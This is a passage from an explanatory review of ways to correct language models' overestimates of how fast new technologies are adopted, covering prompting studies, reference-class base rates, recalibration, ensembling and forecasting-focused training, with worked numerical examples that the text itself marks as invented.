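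The "Base Rate First" prompt asked how often similar events had happened in the past, then told the model to start from that figure and adjust it for the case in question. The idea comes from research on good human forecasters. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. These are some of the results, where a negative change in the Brier score is an improvement:

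| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | | 45.3% |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 | 42.7% |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 | 42.8% |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 | 45.8% |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 | −0.005 | 44.1% |
| Warning about round numbers | +0.011 | +0.007 | 47.9% |
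| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 47.6% |

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so even the best prompts made only a small difference. In the preregistered main analysis, the gain from Base Rate First was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The paper gives a corrected p-value of 0.77. The researchers seem to have applied the correction twice, but applying it once still gives about 0.25. The gain was significant in the simpler analysis, which treated all 390 forecasts as independent. That assumption is hard to justify, because four models answering the same question will often be wrong together.

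Base Rate First lowered the average forecast by 2.5 percentage points. If a model overestimated technology events by 25 points, as the models in Spiro's small sample did, a shift of that size would remove a tenth of the error. But the prompt might have a larger effect on forecasts about new products. Some of the 100 questions were about things like whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The base rate for such a question is close to 50%, so considering the base rate would hardly change a forecast that was already near 50%.

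The Bayesian prompt made forecasts significantly worse in both analyses. It told the model to start with a probability based on history and use Bayes' rule to revise it for each new piece of information. Forecasts made with it were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian reasoning without doing it. The models may also have counted the same evidence more than once. A launch event, an enthusiastic review and a report of strong pre-orders could all result from one publicity campaign, and a model that updates on each separately will become far too confident.

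In a second study, the researchers added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the most promising ones. None of the prompts significantly improved accuracy. Combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning lowered the average forecast to 38.4%, which a planner could easily mistake for a successful correction, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.004. A prompt written by superforecasters, which made the model work through a series of conditional odds, worsened the score by 0.023.

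### Searching for a better prompt

*Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) describes a Metaculus experiment in which one model wrote prompts for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and a forecasting model tried each on 112 Metaculus questions. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to make 25 more, and continued until it had produced 100. The researchers tested the best prompts on 230 other questions.

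The questions were still open, so the researchers scored each forecast against the Metaculus crowd's:

score = 100 × [c(1 + log₂ p) + (1 − c)(1 + log₂(1 − p))]

Here c is the crowd's probability and p is the model's. A forecast of 50% scores zero, and a forecast that matches the crowd's exactly gets the highest possible score. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0 with Metaculus's standard prompt to 21.5 with the best new one, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's rose from −6.4 to 11.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower with both of the prompts selected in its own search. The prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, but they lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

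The improvement didn't last when forecasts were scored against real outcomes. Metaculus (2026) reports that in the autumn 2025 tournament, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the standard one, over about 350 questions. The optimised version did better the following spring, ranking seventh among 65 of Metaculus's own bots, but its score was too uncertain to distinguish it from most of the bots ranked near it.

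A prompt chosen this way could be especially misleading about adoption, because the formula favours agreement with the crowd. If the crowd overestimates how many people will own home robots, the search will favour prompts that produce the same overestimate. The comparison also provides little evidence about ordinary users' prompts, because Metaculus's standard prompt already includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo.

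Surveys of forecasting-bot developers are no more conclusive. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 developers who entered the autumn 2025 tournament. Among the prize winners, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.38 between rigorously calculating base rates and scoring well. In the spring 2026 survey, the correlation was 0.02 across 41 bots. Checking similar questions or markets had a correlation of 0.34, but none of the 33 features in that survey was significant after correction for the number of tests. Developers also reported their own methods, and a bot that calculates base rates badly would count the same as one that calculates them well.

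### Telling a model to avoid bias

There seems to be no published test of telling a model not to overestimate adoption. The table above includes three similar warnings about bias, none of which significantly improved forecasts.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists use to reveal biases in people. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, but the instruction stopped working when the researchers added useful information to it.

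Using a larger model sometimes helped more. In one task, models had to predict the next values in a random series where high or low values tended to persist for a while. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that unusual values would last longer than they did, while larger models from the same families were more accurate. A model would make a similar mistake about adoption if it forecast that sales would stay at the level of an exceptional year.

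Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested another popular remedy on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Instead of one answer, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and the researcher averaged them. Of 45 preregistered tests covering several biases, only one found an effect large enough to matter, and that effect was an increase in error. In a later experiment on probability problems with known answers, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average a set of estimates the model had already given made almost no difference, so the harm came from requesting them. (Asking how likely adoption is to fall below various levels is a different task, because those answers describe a range of outcomes.)

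Jhang also cites a study by Lou and Sun in which an irrelevant number still influenced strong GPT models after an instruction to ignore it. If that also happens with adoption forecasts, telling a model to disregard a manufacturer's sales target may not work, and leaving the target out of the prompt would be safer.

Even an instruction that lowers forecasts might not make them more accurate. If it lowers the forecast for every new product by the same amount, it will reduce a fast-adoption bias on average but won't help distinguish products that will spread quickly, as air fryers did, from those that won't, like self-tying shoes. Any test of the instruction should therefore include products that spread quickly and use both "change" and "persistence" wordings.

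### Recalling a base rate or supplying one

When a model supplies the base rate itself, the figure may come from the same slanted sample as its original forecast. In the earlier example of text that gives each success six times as much space as each failure, a model would give a base rate of 40% when the true one was 10%. Prompting the model to start from that rate would leave the error in place and might make the forecast look better supported than it is.

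A base rate counted from a complete list of products doesn't depend on how much anyone wrote about them. Most historical adoption data leave out failures, which can make the rate wrong, but a reader can inspect the list and add to it. It is hard to check which products underlie a model's estimate that "about a third of similar devices succeed".

No published study appears to compare recalled and supplied base rates for the same forecasts. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In OptimismBench, the models' optimism disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models favoured AI degree programmes much less when given the previous year's number of graduates. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasting, giving Claude Opus 4.8 more past events raised its skill score on the benchmark's "novel futures" from 24% to 58%. These results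 suggest that supplied data help, but none involved a base rate for new products.

In Jhang's experiments, short step-by-step arithmetic brought models close to the correct probability when the problem supplied all the numbers. The Bayesian prompt in Schoenegger and colleagues' study also required models to update a probability, but it made their forecasts worse. This may be because the models had to come up with the starting figure and the strength of the evidence themselves. They were also about two years older than the models Jhang tested, which could also explain the difference.

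Other tests combine too many changes to isolate the effect of base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a news search and a tool for running code, which they could use to estimate base rates. All 12 forecast better with the tools, but the news alone might account for that. A developer identified only as number 81 in Metaculus's collection of advice wrote that the "single biggest lever" was giving the model a base rate from data before any news, then limiting how far its forecast could move from that figure. This resembles the method below, but it is one person's experience without a controlled comparison.

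A direct comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could put the same adoption questions to a model with no base rate, with an instruction to recall one and with one counted from data, then compare the signed errors. Anyone with a reliable list can also check how slanted a model's memory is by asking it for the base rate alone. If the model recalls a share m and the count gives s, the implied imbalance is

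w = [m / (1 − m)] / [s / (1 − s)]

If the model's recalled success rate is 20% and the counted rate is 7%, w is about 3.3, as though its training data contained more than three times as much about each success as about each failure.

### How to build the correction

1. Define the reference class before looking closely at the product. Write down what the products must have in common and the stage at which they enter the class. If the new product is already in 1% of households, each comparison should start when the older product reached 1%.
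2. List every product that qualifies, including those that companies later withdrew. Leave out any that reached the starting point too recently for the full period to have passed, even if they have already succeeded. Otherwise, the list will include recent successes but not recent failures.
3. Count how many reached the target in time.
4. Smooth the result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Without this step, a class with no successes would give a probability of zero.
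5. Work out the growth rate the forecast requires and compare it with those of earlier technologies.
6. Combine the base rate with the model's forecast, using a weight chosen in advance.
7. Adjust the result only for reasons that you can state, and record the size of each adjustment. A reason that helped define the class shouldn't count again here, nor should one that the model has already taken into account.

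It is better to combine the base rate with the model's forecast outside the model than to put the base rate in the prompt. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three small DeepSeek-R1 models the human crowd's current forecast as a reference and found no measurable improvement in how they updated their own forecasts. Larger models may use such a figure better, but a spreadsheet will always apply the chosen weight. If the model needs the base rate, writing it as "2 of 40 products" instead of "5%" may help, since *CogBias* cites evidence that this format makes people and models less likely to neglect base rates.

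### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a household device is in 1% of homes, and a model gives a 35% chance that it will be in 30% of homes five years from now. With a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate required is

r = [ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99)] / 5 ≈ 0.75 per year

That is about twice the rate at which cars replaced horses (0.37). At the cars' rate, the device would be in about 6% of homes after five years and 30% after ten. If only half of households could ever want one, r would have to be even higher, about 0.86. A forecast of such fast growth may be justified, but the model should be able to provide the justification.

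The forecaster finds 40 comparable devices, of which two went from 1% to 30% in five years. The raw base rate is 5%, and the smoothed one is

(2 + 1) / (40 + 2) ≈ 7%

Two successes give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If we initially treat every success rate as equally likely, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 1.5% and 16.5%. Even the top of that range is less than half of the model's 35%.

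To combine the two figures, the forecaster averages their log odds, where a is the weight on the model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a × ln(0.35 / 0.65) + (1 − a) × ln(0.071 / 0.929)

With equal weights (a = 0.5), this gives log odds of −1.59, or a probability of about 17%. A simple average of the percentages would give 21%. Log odds suit small probabilities better because the change from 1% to 2% is much larger in log odds than the change from 50% to 51%, while a simple average counts both changes equally.

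The result also depends on the class. Suppose that both successes were among ten devices that needed no installation, or that a wider search found 120 comparable products but no more successes:

| Reference class | Smoothed base rate | 25% weight on model | 50% weight on model | 75% weight on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 25% | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| 2 of 40 | 7% | 11% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 of 120 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

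With equal weights, changing the reference class moves the answer from 10% to 30%. Defining the class first is important because someone who tried all three could keep whichever gave the forecast they liked. When two classes seem equally reasonable, reporting both answers is more honest than choosing one.

The weight given to a model's forecast should reflect how well the model has forecast similar questions in the past. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combined models' forecasts with those of markets and crowds. Past performance helped predict when a model would beat the market or crowd, but models' stated confidence predicted this no better than guessing. Combining the forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.002, which could have been due to chance. A model probably adds more to a simple base rate than to a market price, which already reflects what traders know about the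 particular case. Without a record of past adoption forecasts, weighting the model and the base rate equally is only a convention.

Suppose the forecaster then learns that a large retailer will include the device free with another product, which neither the base rate nor the model's estimate reflects. One possible rule, similar to the limit that developer 81 used, is that no adjustment may more than double or halve the odds. That would keep the final answer between 9% and 29%. The forecaster might raise it from 17% to 22% and write down all four figures (35%, 7%, 17% and 22%) with the reason. After several dozen forecasts, the forecaster could compare each stage with the outcomes to see whether the base rates and the personal adjustments had helped.

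### When the base rate is the mistake

This correction would have made a forecast about generative AI worse. Suppose someone in November 2022 had asked a model whether the share of American adults using generative AI would rise from 1% to 30% within five years. A forecast of a 35% chance would have been too low, because the share reached 45% in less than two years. Averaging that forecast with a base rate for household devices would have lowered it to 17% and raised the squared error from 0.42 to 0.69.

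One product's success or failure doesn't show whether the method was right. Over many similar products, replacing 35% with 17% improves the expected Brier score if fewer than about 26% of them succeed (the midpoint between the two forecasts) and worsens it if more do. The correction therefore depends on whether the new product is similar enough to those in the class.

Household devices were a poor reference class for chatbots, which needed no new equipment. Free online services that had already reached 1% of adults would have been a better one. If 10 of 25 such services had gone on to reach 30% in five years (another invented figure), the smoothed base rate would have been 41% and the combined forecast 38%.

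To make this distinction before the outcome is known, forecasters can ask what a new user has to buy, install, learn or get permission for. The answer can differ between users of the same technology. A person can try a chatbot in minutes, but a hospital may first have to check its privacy rules and connect the chatbot to patient records. A base rate for free apps would therefore be a poor guide to how soon hospitals adopt chatbots.

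Base rates from older technologies can also be too low, because newer technologies have generally reached other countries sooner after their invention. Using only recent products reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases to count. New laws can make both old and recent base rates misleading, as Britain's carbon price did for coal. If a government required every new home to have a particular device, the number of homes built each year would be a better starting point for a forecast than the success rate of earlier devices.

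## Correcting a model with calibration and training

Besides correcting a model's forecast with base rates from similar products, forecasters can use the model's past errors to adjust its probabilities or train it to give better ones. Researchers have tested both adjustment and training on questions about politics, business and the economy, but apparently not on adoption forecasts, so the measured gains are only indirect evidence that either would improve those forecasts.

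### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

Recalibration starts with a set of past forecasts and their outcomes. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line by logistic regression:

log odds of the outcome = b + a × log odds of the forecast

The slope a corrects over- or underconfidence. The fitted slope is below 1 if the forecasts are too extreme, which pulls them towards 50%, and above 1 if they are too cautious, which pushes them away from 50%. The intercept b shifts every forecast in the same direction, so it is the parameter that can correct a tendency to overestimate how fast technologies are adopted.

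Suppose a model gave 100 products a 20% chance of reaching a tenth of households by a deadline, and gave another 100 products an 80% chance. Ten of the first group and 50 of the second succeeded. The log odds of the forecasts are −1.39 and 1.39, and those of the outcomes are −2.20 and 0, so

a = 2.20 / 2.77 ≈ 0.79 and b = −2.20 / 2 = −1.10

An intercept of −1.10 divides the odds of success by three.

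| Original forecast | Slope only | Intercept only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 57% | 50% |

The slope alone makes the 20% forecasts worse, because they were already too high.

The base-rate method in the previous section has the same form. Giving equal weight to the model and a base rate of 7% is the same as using a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of about −1.3. The forecaster chooses the weight in that method, whereas recalibration estimates the slope and intercept from the model's record.

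The estimate can be very rough. With only 24 questions, as in Spiro's technology sample, the intercept would have a standard error of about 0.45 if 30% of the events happened, so the corrected odds could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### One intercept for every topic

Adoption questions are scarce, but fitting the line to questions on all topics could leave most of the error on adoption uncorrected. For example, a model might be unbiased on other topics but give adoption three times the correct odds. If adoption makes up 5% of the questions, the shared intercept will be roughly 0.05 × −1.10, or −0.055. This lowers a 50% adoption forecast to 49%, when it should be 25%. If the model underestimated the probability of events on other topics, the shared intercept could even raise its adoption forecasts.

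In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a compromise between calibrating all questions together and calibrating each source separately. The test used ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources. All sources share a slope and an intercept, but each has its own offset δ added to the intercept. The fit penalizes each offset by λδ², so a source with few questions doesn't get a large offset by chance.

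The same method could give technology its own offset, which would start small and grow as evidence accumulated. Suppose the data implied an offset of −1.10. With Murphy's setting of λ = 1, the method would apply an offset of roughly −0.79 if the data came from 24 technology questions, and −1.05 if they came from 200.

In Murphy's preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, separate offsets for sources such as Polymarket raised accuracy by 0.98 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for ordinary Platt scaling. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibration produced no overall gain that Murphy could distinguish from chance. Because the offsets were for sources, these tests don't show whether an offset for technology would help.

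### How the AIA Forecaster does it

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and forecast the same event independently. Another language model, the supervisor, looks for disagreements in their reasoning and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. Finally, it multiplies the log odds of the forecast by √3 (about 1.73).

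These are Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, where superforecasters scored 0.1110:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, with log odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |

The full system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the system has applied the slope. Simpler ways of combining the forecasts with a language model did worse than averaging them. For example, asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave a score of 0.1191. Murphy also tried an aggregator based on the AIA system and found it less accurate than a simple average.

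A slope above 1 helps because models often hedge. In one example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a swimming record had a more than 99% chance of standing, but answered 97%. Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from earlier research to avoid fitting it to their own test. When they fitted the scaling to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and just over half of the gain remained. So a correction learned on one kind of question may work less well on another.

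The system has no intercept, so it can't correct a general tendency to forecast too much adoption. Its slope lowers a 35% forecast to 25% but raises a 60% forecast to 67%. If a product's true chance is 40% and bias has raised the forecast to 60%, the slope increases the error. Alur and colleagues warn that this kind of correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%.

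### Averaging models that share a fault

Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For the three models in Spiro's study, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77, this effective number is

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

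Averaging the three models would reduce the variance of the errors by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.77, or 1.3. Part of that correlation comes from the shared outcomes, but averaging can't remove that part of the error either.

The formula covers only the variance, and averaging does not reduce a bias that the models share. Spiro's three models all overestimated the probability of "yes", and their average would still overestimate it by 0.110. An intercept could remove that error.

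### Training on questions with known outcomes

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model forecasts the same event several times, and a program scores each forecast against the outcome, for example with the negative of the squared error. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to the better forecasts. The events have to come after the model's original training data, or the model could reproduce outcomes from that data instead of forecasting them.

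*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because repetition would have let it learn the answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a program generated from news articles. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search for news itself and forecast each event on several dates.

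| Model | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events on 3,965 event-date pairs | 230 events from Polymarket | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The scores in the last row are higher because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer to a question. The DeepSeek result also combines seven forecasts per question, and it was still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151.

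In the Qwen study, training worked much better than averaging. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Brier score on Metaculus questions only from 0.247 to 0.239. Training also cut the model's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. This measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the untrained model expected too much change or too little.

Ye and colleagues gave different models the same articles to find out where their gain came from. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Reading the articles that the trained model had found improved models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which a model also has to do when it forecasts adoption from launch announcements.

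GRPO, a common training algorithm, can make forecasts much too extreme because of how it scales scores. It subtracts the average score for a question from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. The subtraction is harmless, but the division changes the probability that the model learns to give.

If a model's forecasts vary slightly around p, their scores vary in proportion to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't. Dividing by that variation gives the two outcomes these weights, where q is the true probability:

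happens: q / (1 − p); doesn't happen: (1 − q) / p

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation during training can make a correct forecast too extreme. If a product's true chance of success is 20% and the model forecasts 20%, success gets a total weight of 0.25 and failure gets 4. Training then pushes the forecast toward 0.25/4.25, or about 6%. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with the division, compared with 8% without it. Ye and colleagues found that leaving out the division improved Brier scores but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right.

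Most new products fail, so a model that gave nearly all of them a tiny chance of success would no longer seem to overestimate adoption. But it would also miss the products that succeed.

### Can questions about next month teach adoption over decades?

The questions in Turtel and colleagues' 2026 study had deadlines between a few days and several weeks away. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an agent that gets feedback even faster, forecasting live events and training on the outcomes as they arrive. The agent's forecasts improved over eight days of training. Such quick feedback could teach a model that companies often miss their announced dates, or reduce any bias toward answering yes. It would teach the model little about growth rates, because an error in them hardly affects a forecast a few weeks ahead.

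Training on short-term questions could also teach a model to expect too little change over long periods. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, "no" is nearly always the right answer to a question about next month. But the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or 91%. Such a model might badly underestimate a technology that spreads slowly but steadily.

Some evidence suggests that the training helps with longer horizons. Ye and colleagues found that training on several forecast dates per event, rather than one, improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the outcome, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days. These gains may not carry over to forecasts made twenty years ahead.

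*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on questions with deadlines as late as 2028. Training on about 52,000 questions from news articles improved two measures of the model's consistency by 44% and 19%. But consistent answers can still be far too optimistic. A model that gives a 60% chance that a tenth of households will own a robot, and a 40% chance that they won't, is consistent even if 60% is far too high. The training also improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, which suggests that some of what the model learned applies beyond forecasting.

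Researchers could get immediate feedback on long-range forecasts by taking a model that has read only old text, such as talkie, and training it on what happened later. No one appears to have tried this. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option: training on past events that a model remembers poorly, which might include obscure gadgets from the 2000s.

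Few major technologies are available for either calibration or training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. For example, a model rewarded for predicting that television would succeed might learn to predict success for any technology with a screen.

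### Changing the data

Another remedy is to train the model on more of the information that technology writing leaves out. Lee and colleagues suggest training on public statistics as well as prediction markets and news. Their examples are economic indicators, but ownership surveys would work too. A survey that covered 65 products in each of two years could supply 130 questions about ownership levels, including many about products that hardly anyone bought.

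Existing training sets can exclude this material by design. Chandak and colleagues removed every generated question with a numerical answer, which rules out questions about the percentage of households that own something. They also acknowledge that using only news makes their questions unrepresentative. Discontinued products are likely to be missing, as in the news-based tests described earlier.

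Developers could also reweight the text a model first learns from. If people write six times as much about each success as about each failure, giving accounts of successes one-sixth of their usual weight would restore the true odds. But no one has measured this ratio for technology. If it were actually three, the same weighting would make a 10% success rate look like about 5%. The corpus-thinning experiments described earlier also suggest that a model may recover much of the removed information from other text.

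Adding failed products to a set of forecasting questions would be cheaper and easier to test than retraining a model from scratch. Researchers could train one copy of a model on successes alone and another on a complete list of launches, using the same number of questions for each, then compare their signed errors on other products. Both this method and reweighting technology text are still proposals.

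Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity without retraining it. *CogBias* tested activation steering on two open models. It recorded each model's activity as the model read pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged a bias, then used the difference to push the activity away from the bias. This reduced biased answers by 26–32%, whereas prompts warning against biases in judgement had made those biases worse. However, steering against biases in judgement lowered one model's scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. No one seems to have looked for a similar pattern of activity behind fast-adoption bias.

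### Finding out whether the correction went too far

All of these corrections can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. To check for this, researchers need to hold out whole technologies, not just individual questions, when they fit the correction or train the model. If the correction used the outcome for robot vacuums in 2024, a question about robot vacuums in 2025 is hardly a new test. The held-out set also needs technologies that spread quickly, because a correction fitted mostly to failures will underestimate those the most.

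In this invented example, an intercept of −1.10 worked well on past household devices. The researchers then apply it to 50 held-out products. The model originally gave each device a 40% chance and each free online service a 50% chance:

| | Share that succeeded | Signed error before | Signed error after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 household devices | 20% | +0.20 | −0.02 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
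| 20 free online services | 50% | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| All 50 products | 32% | +0.12 | −0.11 | 0.220 | 0.221 |

The signed errors show that the correction nearly removed the bias for devices but created a large one for services. The overall Brier score barely changes, so it does not reveal either effect. Fitting a new intercept to the corrected forecasts also reveals the problem with services. The intercept should be close to zero, but for services it is +1.10, which exactly reverses the correction.

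The researchers could keep the correction for devices and drop it for services. They would then need to test that decision on new products, because they would have used the held-out set to make it.
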